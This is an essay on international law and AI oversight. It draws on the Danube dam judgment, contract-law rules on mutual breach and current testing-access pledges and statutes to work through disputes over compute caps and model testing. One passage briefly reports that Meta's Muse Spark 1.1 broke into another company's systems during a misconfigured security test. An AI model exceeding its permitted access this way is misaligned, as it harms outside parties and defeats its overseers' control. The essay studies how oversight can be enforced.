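In 1969 the International Court of Justice decided the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases, in which West Germany disagreed with Denmark and the Netherlands about how to divide the seabed. The Court rejected the method that Denmark and the Netherlands considered binding and told the three states to negotiate a fair division. It said that talks are not meaningful when either side "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it". The Court later repeated this passage in the Danube judgment. The three states signed boundary treaties in 1971.

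An earlier arbitration over Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, shows why the duty to negotiate does not require agreement. The lake's water naturally flows into Spain. France planned to send the water through a power station on the French side and return an equal quantity to the river before the border. Spain argued that the border treaties required its prior consent. The tribunal held in 1957 that France had to consult Spain and take its interests into account, but that Spain had no veto. It also gave examples of bad faith, such as breaking off talks without justification, delaying abnormally, ignoring agreed procedures, or systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals and interests.

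In the *Pulp Mills* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice added that a state may not approve a disputed project while it is still obliged to negotiate over it, because approval leaves little to negotiate about. A 1975 treaty required Uruguay to notify Argentina of works that might harm the river on their border and, if Argentina objected, to negotiate for up to 180 days. Uruguay breached the treaty by authorising two mills before that process had finished. But when the period ended without agreement, Uruguay was free to build at its own risk. The Court found no breach of the treaty's rules on pollution and treated its finding of a procedural breach as sufficient redress, so the mill that had opened did not have to close.

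A could propose that B delete its oversized model, and B could defend keeping it, but A would have to discuss other options and B would have to discuss deletion. If A offered a meeting and let its treaty notice run out after ten days, it would struggle to show that it had meant to negotiate. Either government could still reject the final text for honest reasons. The standstill rule in *Pulp Mills* depended on the wording of the 1975 treaty, so A and B could not assume that it applied to them, but the cap would still forbid another oversized run.

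### What Hungary and Slovakia wanted

By 1997 Variant C, the Czechoslovak diversion of the Danube, had been running for nearly five years. Hungary wanted the International Court of Justice to order Slovakia to stop it permanently and restore the river's earlier flow. It claimed half the natural flow where the river met the border, under a separate 1976 agreement on boundary waters. It also wanted joint control of the installations, a joint environmental assessment and a guarantee that Slovakia would not repeat the diversion. It suggested that a lump sum might be the easiest way to settle the financial claims.

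Slovakia wanted Hungary to return to the treaty and pay compensation that included interest and lost profits. But it was willing to let the two states decide later whether to build the Nagymaros dam, and to give up running the Gabčíkovo turbines mainly at peak hours if both sides accepted clear evidence of environmental damage. Slovakia also sought a guarantee against further Hungarian breaches, and argued that keeping the river closed at Čunovo already provided one.

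### Restoring the purpose of the treaty

The Court first ruled on past conduct and then, in paragraphs 130 to 154, told the two states what to do next. This second part starts from the finding that the treaty was still in force and took precedence over more general rules.

However, neither state had fully carried out the treaty for years, and the Court took into account what had happened in that time. It said that enforcing the original terms might have been correct in 1989 or 1992 but could be "a miscarriage of justice if prescribed in 1997". Both states had effectively given up peak-hour operation, so there was no longer any point in building Nagymaros, which was meant to even out the surges it would have caused. The Court also would not order the works at Čunovo to be demolished if they could adequately serve the treaty's objectives.

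The Court held that facts created by wrongful conduct do not determine the law, which was its answer to the concern that this reasoning might seem to reward Czechoslovakia for its breach. It accepted that the dam existed but found Slovakia's sole control of it incompatible with the treaty. Because the dam, at Čunovo, had taken over the role planned for the one at Dunakiliti, on Hungarian soil, it should have a similar status and be operated jointly. Hungary would share equally in its operation, management and benefits.

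The treaty's objectives were energy, navigation, flood control and environmental protection. None had absolute priority, and the states had to consider how to achieve all of them. Fitzmaurice cites the water lawyer Charles Bourne, who concluded that environmental protection therefore did not get the preference Hungary had sought. But the Court required the two states to apply current environmental standards, not those of 1977, and to find a satisfactory volume of water for the old riverbed. It did not set the volume. It recommended outside help with the talks and said that willingness to accept it would be evidence of good faith.

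The operative orders passed by large majorities.

| Order | Votes | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate in good faith and take all necessary measures to achieve the treaty's objectives | 13–2 | Herczegh, Fleischhauer |
| Establish joint operation, unless the parties agree otherwise | 13–2 | Herczegh, Fleischhauer |
| Compensate each other, unless the parties agree otherwise | 12–3 | Oda, Koroma, Vereshchetin |
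| Settle the construction and operating accounts under the treaty | 13–2 | Herczegh, Fleischhauer |

Herczegh and Fleischhauer thought Hungary had validly ended the treaty, so there was nothing to restore. Schwebel and Rezek had voted with them on termination but supported all four orders. The three judges who opposed mutual compensation had earlier voted that Czechoslovakia was entitled to put Variant C into operation, and on that view Slovakia owed Hungary nothing for it.

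### Debts in both directions

Hungary had to compensate Slovakia for abandoning the works, a decision that had delayed the power station and changed how it ran. Slovakia had to compensate Hungary for taking Hungary's share of the river, and was responsible for Czechoslovakia's conduct as well as its own. The Court had not been asked to set the amounts, but it observed that the two countries could resolve compensation satisfactorily as part of an overall settlement if each gave up all its financial claims.

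Cancelling the claims favours whichever side owes more. If Hungary owed 900 million euros and Slovakia owed 600 million, Slovakia would give up a net 300 million, though both would avoid years of argument about the value of a damaged wetland and a late power station. Cancellation is easier to accept when nobody knows which debt is larger. The Court therefore suggested cancellation but did not order it, and a state that expected a net payment could refuse.

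The costs of building and running Čunovo were a separate matter. Hungary had to pay a proportionate share of them if it wanted a share of the benefits. A party could therefore no longer owe compensation for breaking the treaty and still have to pay for what it received.

### After the judgment

The six months allowed by the special agreement ran out on 25 March 1998. By then negotiators had initialled a draft framework agreement, and the Slovak government had approved it. The Slovak Spectator's *Gabčíkovo dam dispute drags on* (1998) reports that Hungary wanted to study the fine print further, mostly because of environmental concerns. According to the Wilson Center's *Solving The Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Dam Conflict*, Prime Minister Gyula Horn tried too late to back away from the deal, and his party lost that year's election. The new government strongly opposed any dam on the Hungarian Danube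 and disavowed the draft.

Slovakia went back to the Court on 3 September. According to the International Court of Justice's *Slovakia requests an additional Judgment* (1998), Slovakia wanted a finding that Hungary was responsible for the failure to agree, a binding framework agreement by 1 January 1999 and a final treaty in force by 30 June 2000. If the two countries missed either date, they would have to comply with the 1977 treaty in its "spirit and terms", and either could ask the Court to allocate responsibility and reparation.

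The Court never ruled on this request, so it did not decide whether Hungary had broken its duty to negotiate. Hungary had a fair defence, because initialling normally fixes a text without binding the state, and a new government may reject a draft its predecessor liked. A long refusal to propose an alternative would have been harder to defend under the standard in the Lake Lanoux award.

The two states resumed talks and reported to the Court from time to time. According to Panovics, experts began substantive negotiations in 2005. Beham, in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, found that fifteen years of talks had produced nothing substantial, and considered a follow-up judgment or a case before the European Union's court as alternatives. In June 2017, almost nineteen years after making its request, Slovakia asked to discontinue it, and Hungary did not object. The International Court of Justice's *The Court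 places on record the discontinuance by Slovakia of the procedure* (2017) notes that both states kept the right to ask for an additional judgment later.

Talks picked up again in 2024, when officials and experts met seven times in less than half a year, according to European Newsroom. In June 2025 the Slovak environment minister, Tomáš Taraba, said that a deal was nearly ready and would require a change to the treaty (TASR, *Taraba*). bne IntelliNews' *Hungary, Slovakia close to deal on Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros HPP, Hungarian energy minister confirms* (2025) describes a draft under which Hungary would give up the Nagymaros dam for good and accept the 1992 diversion. Hungary hoped to get up to 10 percent more water. It could buy electricity from the plant at a favourable price but would not become a co-owner. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary and Slovakia closer on agreement about regulating water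 flow* adds that Hungary wanted a third of the plant's output.

The draft departed from the joint operation the Court had ordered, which was allowed because the order applied "unless the Parties otherwise agree". The draft had critics in both countries. bne IntelliNews' *Slovak opposition accuses government of siding with Hungary in ending Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros dispute* (2025) reports that Tamara Stohlová, a Slovak opposition legislator, asked why her country should hand over half of a "national treasure". Environmental groups had already rejected electricity as compensation for an unlawful diversion. Neither government is known to have signed the draft.

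Hungary and Slovakia were still disputing the volume of water in August 2026, when drought forced Hungary's Paks nuclear plant to reduce its output. ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026) reports that Hungary asked for more than the usual 400 cubic metres a second and Slovakia refused. In TASR's *T. Taraba*, the Slovak minister says that a larger release would have left Slovakia short of water within two days. He attributes the 400 cubic metres to the Hague judgment, but the judgment left the two states to agree on the volume. Hungary's foreign minister, Anita Orbán, described it more accurately as an internationally agreed flow, according to STVR's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary*.

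### Should the Court have decided more?

*The Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Judgment and Its Contribution to the Development of International Law* (Forlati, Mbengue and McGarry, 2020) calls the Court's approach to settling the dispute unusual. The Wilson Center is more critical, pointing out that the Court did not divide the water, order the cancellation of claims or settle Hungary's rights in managing Gabčíkovo. The two states most needed answers on these issues, and nearly three decades of inconclusive talks support the complaint.

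The best defence of the Court is that a satisfactory flow depended on contradictory scientific reports and on how much electricity each society would give up for a healthier river. No legal rule gave the judges a number, and any number might have needed changing as conditions changed. The states had also chosen, in their special agreement, to include a negotiating stage and a way to return to the Court. Slovakia returned once but did not pursue its request. *The ICJ Judgment in the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project Case and Its Aftermath* argues that the judgment met most of Hungary's goals, which suggests that the judgment's vagueness was not the only obstacle, though the paper's author, Boldizsár Nagy, had been one of Hungary's counsel.

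The defence is convincing for the project's final design but less so for the years of waiting. The Court could have set a provisional flow to apply until the parties agreed on a permanent one. It did make joint operation the rule unless they agreed otherwise, but it gave no date or details, so nothing changed when the talks failed. Both governments could also tolerate delay, because Slovakia kept the river and the power station and Hungary avoided building a dam it did not want. A joint remedy for A and B should therefore set dates and provisional quantities, and make each side lose something by waiting.

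### A draft settlement for A and B

The following terms are invented. They assume that A and B sign a settlement on 1 September, with the cap, the visits and the chip licences still in force.

By then B has missed four visits, or 40 test days, because A refused two visits in February and cancelled two in May. About 33,300 chips, a third of the year's total, are overdue. B has trained a model with 5 x 10^26 FLOP more than the treaty allowed. A can still provide the visits and the chips, but B cannot fully undo its training run, even by deleting the model.

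The settlement therefore treats the model much as the Court treated Variant C, by bringing it under the treaty instead of destroying it. The comparison is limited because two states can run one dam together. Giving A a copy of the model would put an oversized model in both countries, so A should receive access only for testing.

| By | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Withdraws its notice of termination and resumes normal chip licences | Confirms that the cap binds it and stops using the model to develop others |
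| 30 September | Licenses a quarter of the overdue chips | Gives the run's operating records to a neutral expert and orders its developers to observe a lower cap |
| 31 October | Hosts one replacement visit and licenses another quarter | Hosts A's testers for ten days with the oversized model |
| 30 November | Licenses another quarter | Gives the expert a list of all copies of the model and records of its use |
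| 31 December | Hosts a second replacement visit and licenses the last quarter | Lets the expert check the list and the records on site |
| 30 April | Hosts two more replacement visits, unless the expert has confirmed the leak | Continues to observe the lower cap |
| 31 July | Drops its financial claims | Drops its financial claims, and the ordinary cap returns |

**Chips.** From September to December, A would license about 16,700 chips a month, twice the normal rate. This would bring the year's total to 100,000 and fully meet A's duty, since the treaty sets only an annual total. Each quarter of the overdue chips would depend on B taking the step listed beside it. If B missed a step, A could hold back that month's overdue chips but not the normal licences or the visits. If A failed to deliver, B could postpone its next disclosure but could not exceed the lower cap.

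**Visits.** The replacement visits come on top of the usual four a year. The two that A refused in February are scheduled last because A may not owe them. The expert would report on the alleged leak by 31 January. If B's testers had leaked information in breach of a duty, B would lose those two visits. If the evidence were inconclusive, the visits would go ahead, because A is seeking to excuse its refusal. Meanwhile, the testers would work under written confidentiality rules.

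**The lower cap.** From 1 October to 31 July no run in B could use more than 0.5 x 10^27 FLOP, half the normal limit. Any run in progress during that time would count, and so would all the training stages of a single model. The ten months come from the time that 100,000 chips at 40 percent utilisation would need for one run at the ordinary cap:

10^27 / (100,000 x 10^15 x 0.4) = 2.5 x 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days

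B would give up roughly one full-sized run and could train a half-sized model instead. This reduction would equal its earlier excess. If the operating records showed that B had 200,000 chips available for such runs, five months would be enough.

**The oversized model.** B could keep using the model to serve existing users. B could not train it further, use it to generate training data or help build a successor, or pass it to anyone else. These limits would end when the expert found that B had a model that performed as well and was trained within the cap. Before the October test, the two governments would agree on a list of dangerous abilities, such as breaking into a power grid unaided. If the test revealed one, B would have to take the model out of use. The Court accepted Variant C because it could still serve the treaty's objectives, and that reasoning would not cover a model with abilities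 the cap was meant to prevent.

A and B would choose an expert by 10 September, and if they could not agree, the president of the International Court of Justice would be asked to choose. The expert would see B's operating records and A's evidence of a leak, but would give each government only the conclusions drawn from the other's material. The expert could then determine when the run passed the cap without giving A's engineers the details of B's cluster.

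Both governments would suspend their financial claims in September and drop them only when the last step was complete. A state that abandoned the settlement halfway would face the other's claims again. Hungary and Slovakia had little reason to fear this while their talks made little progress.

### Objections to the draft

A would object that B keeps the benefit of its breach, because the model B trained in violation of the treaty would still be running at the end of the settlement. A state considering a violation might conclude that the penalty would be a few months of smaller training runs.

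The lower cap and the limits on use partly answer this objection, because the cap keeps B from training another large model and the limits stop it from building on the first one. The cap is also easier to check, at least at sites the expert knows about. The limits on use are weaker because B could secretly let the model write training software or design experiments, and records from declared sites would not reveal it. If the October test suggested only a small gain in capability, A could reasonably accept that risk. If it suggested a large one, A should insist that the draft also require B to take the model out of use before any more overdue chips arrive, even if the model had none of the abilities on the list.

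B would complain that it is paying twice. It loses a full-sized run under the lower cap, and it has also gone without chips that A promised. Under the schedule, each quarter of the overdue chips arrives about four months late. At 40 percent utilisation, that delay costs B:

33,300 chips x 10^15 x 0.4 x 1.05 x 10^7 seconds ≈ 1.4 x 10^26 FLOP

That is 28 percent of B's excess, and A withheld the chips to obtain reparation for that same excess, so B is right to ask for credit. Subtracting the computation lost to the delay leaves 3.6 x 10^26 FLOP to deduct, which would raise the temporary cap from 0.5 x 10^27 to 0.64 x 10^27 FLOP. The subtraction is rough, because late chips reduce B's total computation while the lower cap restricts its largest model. A might reply that its losses include the assurance it had before April, which can't be measured in FLOP. But the higher cap would still keep B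 well below the ordinary limit, and A would give up little by accepting it.

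## Pledges and contracts on testing access

The settlement drafted for State A and State B depends on a treaty that obliges each to admit the other's testers. Governments that test AI models today do so under agreements with the companies that make them, and some governments and companies have also signed public declarations. If both sides break such an arrangement, the law of treaties and countermeasures is of little use, because a company is not a state and a declaration may create no legal duty. Each side's options depend on whether it has a pledge, a contract or a statutory power.

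### What the current instruments promise

The American testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024, when CAISI was called the US AI Safety Institute, it signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. MeriTalk reports that the memoranda gave the institute access to major new models before and after release.

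By May 2026 CAISI had renegotiated its earlier agreements and signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, that evaluators from across government may take part, and that some tests may happen in classified settings. No copy of the agreements is known to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are binding contracts, what the testers must keep secret or how either side can leave. The confidentiality terms are especially important because a leak would be harder to trace if several agencies saw the results.

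The terms of British testing are no clearer. Anthropic gave the UK institute Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart. The British government has published its 2025 memoranda on AI cooperation with Anthropic and OpenAI, but they are general and voluntary, and they do not set out the terms of a test.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, and the final order does not authorise mandatory licensing (Tom's Hardware, *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*). Officials finished a detailed framework by August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it was still confidential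 on 10 September. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the government would hold models in high-security environments, log access in detail and limit use by the company's own employees.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed in September 2026, is public and about a page long. It calls for each company to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an independent external auditor and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method.

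In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign investment in the United States, argues that the Accord compels nothing. Its signers "believe" that each company "should" adopt the controls, and the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* also describes the companies as "committed to doing this", but that phrase gives no government or outside tester a right to enforce the commitment.

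The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated 9 November 2026, goes further on testing. In the text published by Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories also agree to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings. The text does not define "non-sensitive", so a company and a tester could disagree about whether a publication was a leak or was required by the pledge. It also has no clause on breach, sanctions or exit. It lists nine governments and nine companies, whereas BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six governments and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

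The Indian Express reports that the United States and China agreed in September to a dialogue on AI, but it does not cite an agreed text or mention test visits. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that the leaders of other countries called that month for work towards an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither the United States nor China joined them.

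| Arrangement | Access for outside testers | Confidentiality | Breach and exit | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | US government, before and after release | Terms not public | Terms not public | No published copy known |
| British testing arrangements | UK institute, sometimes before release | Detailed terms not public | Detailed terms not public | General memoranda only |
| White House review framework | US government, up to 30 days before release | Secure sites and logged access, reportedly | Voluntary, other terms not public | Unpublished on 10 September |
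| White House Accord | An external auditor for each company | No known terms | No known terms | Public |
| Paris Call | Independent evaluators, where appropriate | Only non-sensitive findings published | No terms | Public |
| US-China dialogue | None reported | None reported | None reported | No agreed text cited |

### When both sides drop a pledge

Suppose a company has pledged to let a government institute test each new model, and the government has pledged to keep the results secret. A tester then leaks some results, and the company stops answering the institute's messages. If neither pledge was binding, either side may stop cooperating, much as states may use retorsion, which is unfriendly but lawful. The conditions for countermeasures do not apply, because they govern responses that would otherwise be unlawful. The public may care which side broke its pledge first, but the order does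 not change what either side may do.

Other laws still apply. In the United States, a federal official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime, regardless of what the agency promised. A company that advertises independent tests after it has stopped allowing them could face action by the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law against deceiving consumers.

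Either side can also use publicity, but only if outsiders know what both sides promised and did. Under the White House framework, neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even say that a review took place. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model, but a company that had held a model back could have said nothing. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked the president to publish the framework's standards and operational details, while accepting that he might withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

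*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests publishing the capability thresholds that trigger a review and keeping the test methods classified, as the government has long done with export rules for encryption. Publishing the thresholds would expose a company that failed to submit a model above them. It would help less if the company blamed its delay on a leak that the government denied.

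Withholding benefits can put more pressure on the other side, but a government usually has far more to withhold than a company does. A company can withhold unreleased models and its engineers' help, while a government can take away contracts or access to a market. Earlier in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved in June. De Mooy also mentions an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days.

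Neither measure is known to be a response to a broken testing pledge. But a company deciding whether to refuse a voluntary test would probably remember both, and De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting is worse for them. Such measures need their own legal basis because they affect rights that do not come from the pledge. The government could not defend an unlawful export order by showing that the company had broken its pledge.

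Regulation is the remaining tool. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*, the law professor Florian Martin-Bariteau argues that the Paris Call will fail unless regulators follow it up. The signers of the White House Accord accepted that it might make sense to turn their steps into law. Breaches by both sides complicate the argument for regulation, because a government that has just leaked a company's test results is poorly placed to ask for a legal right to see more of them.

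### How contract law treats two breaches

If the promises form a contract, each failure to keep them is a breach, and a court or arbitrator can decide how one side's breach affects the other's. The UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, published by an intergovernmental institute, are a useful guide. Parties can choose them for their contract, and arbitrators sometimes consult them, though they are not a treaty.

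Article 7.1.2 prevents a party from relying on the other's non-performance to the extent that its own act or omission caused it. The official commentary gives the example of a landowner who locks out a builder and then complains that work has not begun. The article does not treat this delay as a failure by the builder, so the builder needs no excuse and the owner cannot terminate the contract. If the lockout caused only part of the delay, the builder is responsible for the rest.

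Article 80 of the UN Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods contains the same rule in almost the same words. The Convention would not normally govern a test visit, because a visit is not a sale of goods, but it shows that states have accepted this approach to causation in a binding treaty.

Article 7.1.3 of the Principles is the contract version of the non-performance defence. If both parties must perform at the same time, either may wait until the other offers to do so. If one must perform first, the other may wait until it has. If the first party has performed only in part, the commentary allows the other to withhold performance only if that is consistent with good faith, so a trivial default would not normally justify withholding all performance. Under Article 7.3.4, a party that reasonably expects a fundamental failure by the other may also demand assurance of performance,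 and withhold its own in the meantime.

American courts ask whether one side had already committed a material breach when the other's performance fell due. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American case law, a party does not have to perform its remaining duties while the other side's material failure remains uncured. To decide whether a failure is material, courts consider how much of the expected benefit the injured party lost and whether money could make up for it. They also consider what the party in breach would forfeit, how likely it is to correct the failure and whether it acted in good faith.

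When both sides have breached a contract, the outcome can depend on whether the first breach was material. In *K & G Construction v. Harris* (Maryland, 1960), a subcontractor's bulldozer knocked down a wall of a house, causing $3,400 of damage. The subcontractor would not pay for it, the contractor withheld the next monthly payment, and the subcontractor walked off the job. The court held that the damage was a material breach, so the contractor had been entitled to withhold the money and the subcontractor had committed another breach by leaving.

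In *Walker & Co. v. Harrison*, a 1957 Michigan case, a dry cleaner stopped paying rent on a neon sign because the sign company was slow to clean it after someone hit it with a tomato. The court found the delay irritating but not material, so the dry cleaner was the party in material breach and owed the rest of the rent. A party that withholds performance over another's breach therefore acts at its own risk, as does a state that takes countermeasures.

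### A leak followed by a late test

In a hypothetical case, an AI company and a government testing institute have a binding contract. The company must give the institute access to each new model for the 30 days before release, and the institute must keep the results confidential. Neither side pays the other, and the contract has no clause on breach.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 June | A tester gives a journalist confidential results from an earlier model |
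| 5 June | The company demands that the institute remove the tester and replace the login system the tester used |
| 15 June | Access to a new model falls due, but the company withholds it |
| 22 June | The institute finishes both steps |
| 5 July | The company opens access |
| 15 July | The company releases the model |

The institute gets 10 days with the model instead of 30. Under Article 7.1.2, it cannot complain about the days it lost because of its own leak. The company can argue that it had no safe way to open access before 22 June, which accounts for seven of the 20 missing days. That argument would be weaker if other testers could have worked at the company's office from 15 June. But the leak does not explain the 13 missing days after 22 June, so the company owed 23 days of access and gave 10.

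Article 7.1.3 gives a similar result if the company promised access in return for confidentiality. The more sensible reading is that the company could withhold access only until the institute was able to protect new results, because the institute could then perform its side again. A literal reading might let the company withhold access forever, since the leaked results can never be made secret again. The company's demand of 5 June also fits Article 7.3.4 if one leak gave it reason to fear a fundamental failure. The institute's changes met that demand.

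Under the American rule, the result depends on what the tester disclosed. Disclosing a way to bypass the model's safeguards would probably be a material breach. If the journalist learned only that the model had scored slightly below its predecessor, the leak might be closer to a minor breach, like the tomato on the sign.

| Rule | 15 to 22 June (7 days) | 22 June to 5 July (13 days) |
|---|---|---|
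| UNIDROIT Article 7.1.2 | No breach, if the leak prevented safe access | Breach |
| UNIDROIT Article 7.1.3 | No breach, if access was promised for confidentiality | Breach, if the institute could again protect results |
| American rule, material leak | No breach | Breach, if the institute had cured its failure |
| American rule, minor leak | Breach | Breach |

Causation is the better test for this kind of dispute because it divides the delay between the two sides, whereas a finding that the leak was minor would make the company responsible for all 20 days. It requires evidence of what each side could have done on each date, but an arbitrator could probably reconstruct most of this if both sides kept access logs.

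The institute's claim for the 13 days and the company's claim for the harm from the leak can proceed together. But money is a poor remedy for a missed pre-release test. An order in early July postponing the release by 13 days would have been worth more to the institute. If the institute were an American agency, the company would probably have to take its claim to the US Court of Federal Claims, which mainly awards money. That court might also doubt that an agreement without payment was meant to give either side a right to damages.

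The institute could not respond to the late access by publishing its results on the new model. The company's secrets would remain confidential even if it had broken its promise about dates. If one side terminated the contract, Article 7.3.5 of the Principles would still preserve terms meant to apply afterwards, such as confidentiality. Under the American rule, however, the institute could try to argue that a material delay had released it from its remaining duties.

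Testers can also fail without leaking anything. Nolan reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 broke into another company's systems during a security test in which it had unintended internet access. Irregular, the outside testing firm, had misconfigured the test. If Meta had then delayed Irregular's next test under a contract based on the Principles, Irregular could not have complained about the time it needed to repair its own setup, only about being kept out for months after the repair.

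### Powers that do not depend on a bargain

A regulator with statutory powers can demand access without showing that it has kept its side of an agreement. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office may evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the company's documents are not enough. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through a programming interface or other technical means. Its enforcement powers over these models have applied since 2 August 2026. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

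Suppose a Commission official leaked the results of one evaluation and the AI Office then asked to test another model. The company could not withhold access in return, because its duty comes from legislation, not an exchange of promises. Article 78 requires the Commission to protect trade secrets, and the company could seek compensation if the Commission breached that duty. The company could also ask the EU courts to annul the request, for example as disproportionate, and to suspend it until they ruled. A judge would then decide whether access could wait, whereas under a contract the company would make that decision first.

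The EU courts have dealt with a leak that both sides helped cause. In 1973 Stanley Adams gave the Commission documents about anti-competitive practices at his employer, the Swiss drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission later gave copies to the company, which used them to identify him, and Switzerland convicted him of economic espionage. In 1985 the Court of Justice held that the Commission had breached its duty of confidentiality, but halved its liability because Adams had also been careless. He had not warned the Commission that the documents could identify him, and he had returned to Switzerland. The Court divided responsibility much as the Principles would, but the leak did not free Hoffmann-La Roche from competition law.

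Chinese regulators can also examine the training data and algorithms behind AI services offered to the public in mainland China, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. The current rules do not give independent outside evaluators a continuing role while a company develops a model, so a state that wanted foreign testers to have that role could not rely on these powers alone.

Governments can also negotiate agreements under a statute. When CFIUS identifies a security risk in a foreign investment, it can negotiate conditions with the companies. According to the former official in Homeland Security Newswire, the law requires these agreements to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The companies help shape the terms, but the committee gets its authority over the investment from the statute and would keep it even if an official mishandled a document.

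The European Commission may be unable to demand access to a model before its release, when voluntary testing is most useful, because Article 2 of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The American and British institutes already see some unreleased models by agreement. If a company withdrew from its agreement after a leak, European law might not replace the lost access until the model was on the market.

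## Enforcement clauses written in advance

State A and State B have no regulator above them, but they could have written their own rules on breach into the treaty. Under Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the general rules do not apply where special rules govern the same question. A treaty can therefore settle who decides whether a breach occurred, how long the injured state must wait and what it may withhold. States have similar freedom over termination under the Vienna Convention, because Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach.

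A special clause replaces the general law only where the two conflict or where the parties clearly meant to exclude the general law. A promise to consult does not rule out countermeasures, since a state can consult first and then take them. If A and B wanted a list of permitted responses to be complete, they would have to state that in the treaty.

World Trade Organization (WTO) members have replaced much of the general law with rules agreed in advance. A member that thinks another has broken the rules must bring the case to a panel rather than decide for itself, and it may retaliate only with authorisation and at a level equivalent to the harm. The WTO agreement on disputes also says that members should not link complaints and counter-complaints about distinct matters, so a state accused over steel cannot defend itself by pointing to the accuser's cotton subsidies. But the WTO's appeal body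 stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments, and since then a losing state has been able to stall a case by appealing. Lawyers disagree about whether the winner may then use ordinary countermeasures. A compute treaty should say what happens if its own procedure stops working.

### Who decides that a party is in breach

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a 2023 draft, did not say what would happen if both sides breached it. It would have banned AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, but for disputes it offered only consultation, followed by negotiation or another peaceful method the parties chose. States would have reported suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response. The draft left a stronger system for later and had the parties promise to negotiate in good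 faith over an enforcement agency. If both sides had broken the treaty, general international law would have governed almost everything.

Even a treaty with elaborate institutions may have no way to force an end to a dispute. The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, provides for an executive council and a conference of all its members. But the Federation of American Scientists' *Article VI*, a guide to the treaty's dispute rules, notes that neither body can impose a resolution.

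*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, monitor those above 10^22 and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. A state that suspects a breach would notify the suspected state, which would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. MIRI started from the ten days that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows and shortened them because AI develops so fast.

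If the explanation did not settle the matter, the complaining state could go to an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The Council could require more monitoring, make the offender give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. But it would decide by consensus, and the draft does not require a member to stand aside when its own conduct is in question. If two members had both cheated, each could block the finding against itself, or they could agree to drop both complaints. Other parties could complain but would have no vote.

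Inspections have a similar weakness. The Council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, and the state under inspection would also have to approve the inspectors. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's council vote against it, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. MIRI's draft cites the Convention as its model but reverses this default. MIRI could not have copied the rule exactly, because its Council would have only two members, and excluding the accuser and the accused would leave nobody to vote.

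The draft partly makes up for this by letting the United States and China each run its own verification programme, with full access to what the treaty's technical staff collect. Each government could then be sure that the other had breached the treaty, yet still be unable to obtain a finding. A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP also needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. During a dispute, each side could therefore block the other's medium-sized runs while claiming only to use its right of approval. A deadline for decisions and a duty to give reasons for refusals would make that right harder to abuse.

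### Protective actions and the ban on force

Article XII of the MIRI draft allows "protective actions" against a state that is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. The acting state needs credible evidence, and its action must be necessary and proportionate. Except in an emergency, it must first try milder measures such as sanctions. It must publish its reasons and the conditions on which it will stop. Other parties may not retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

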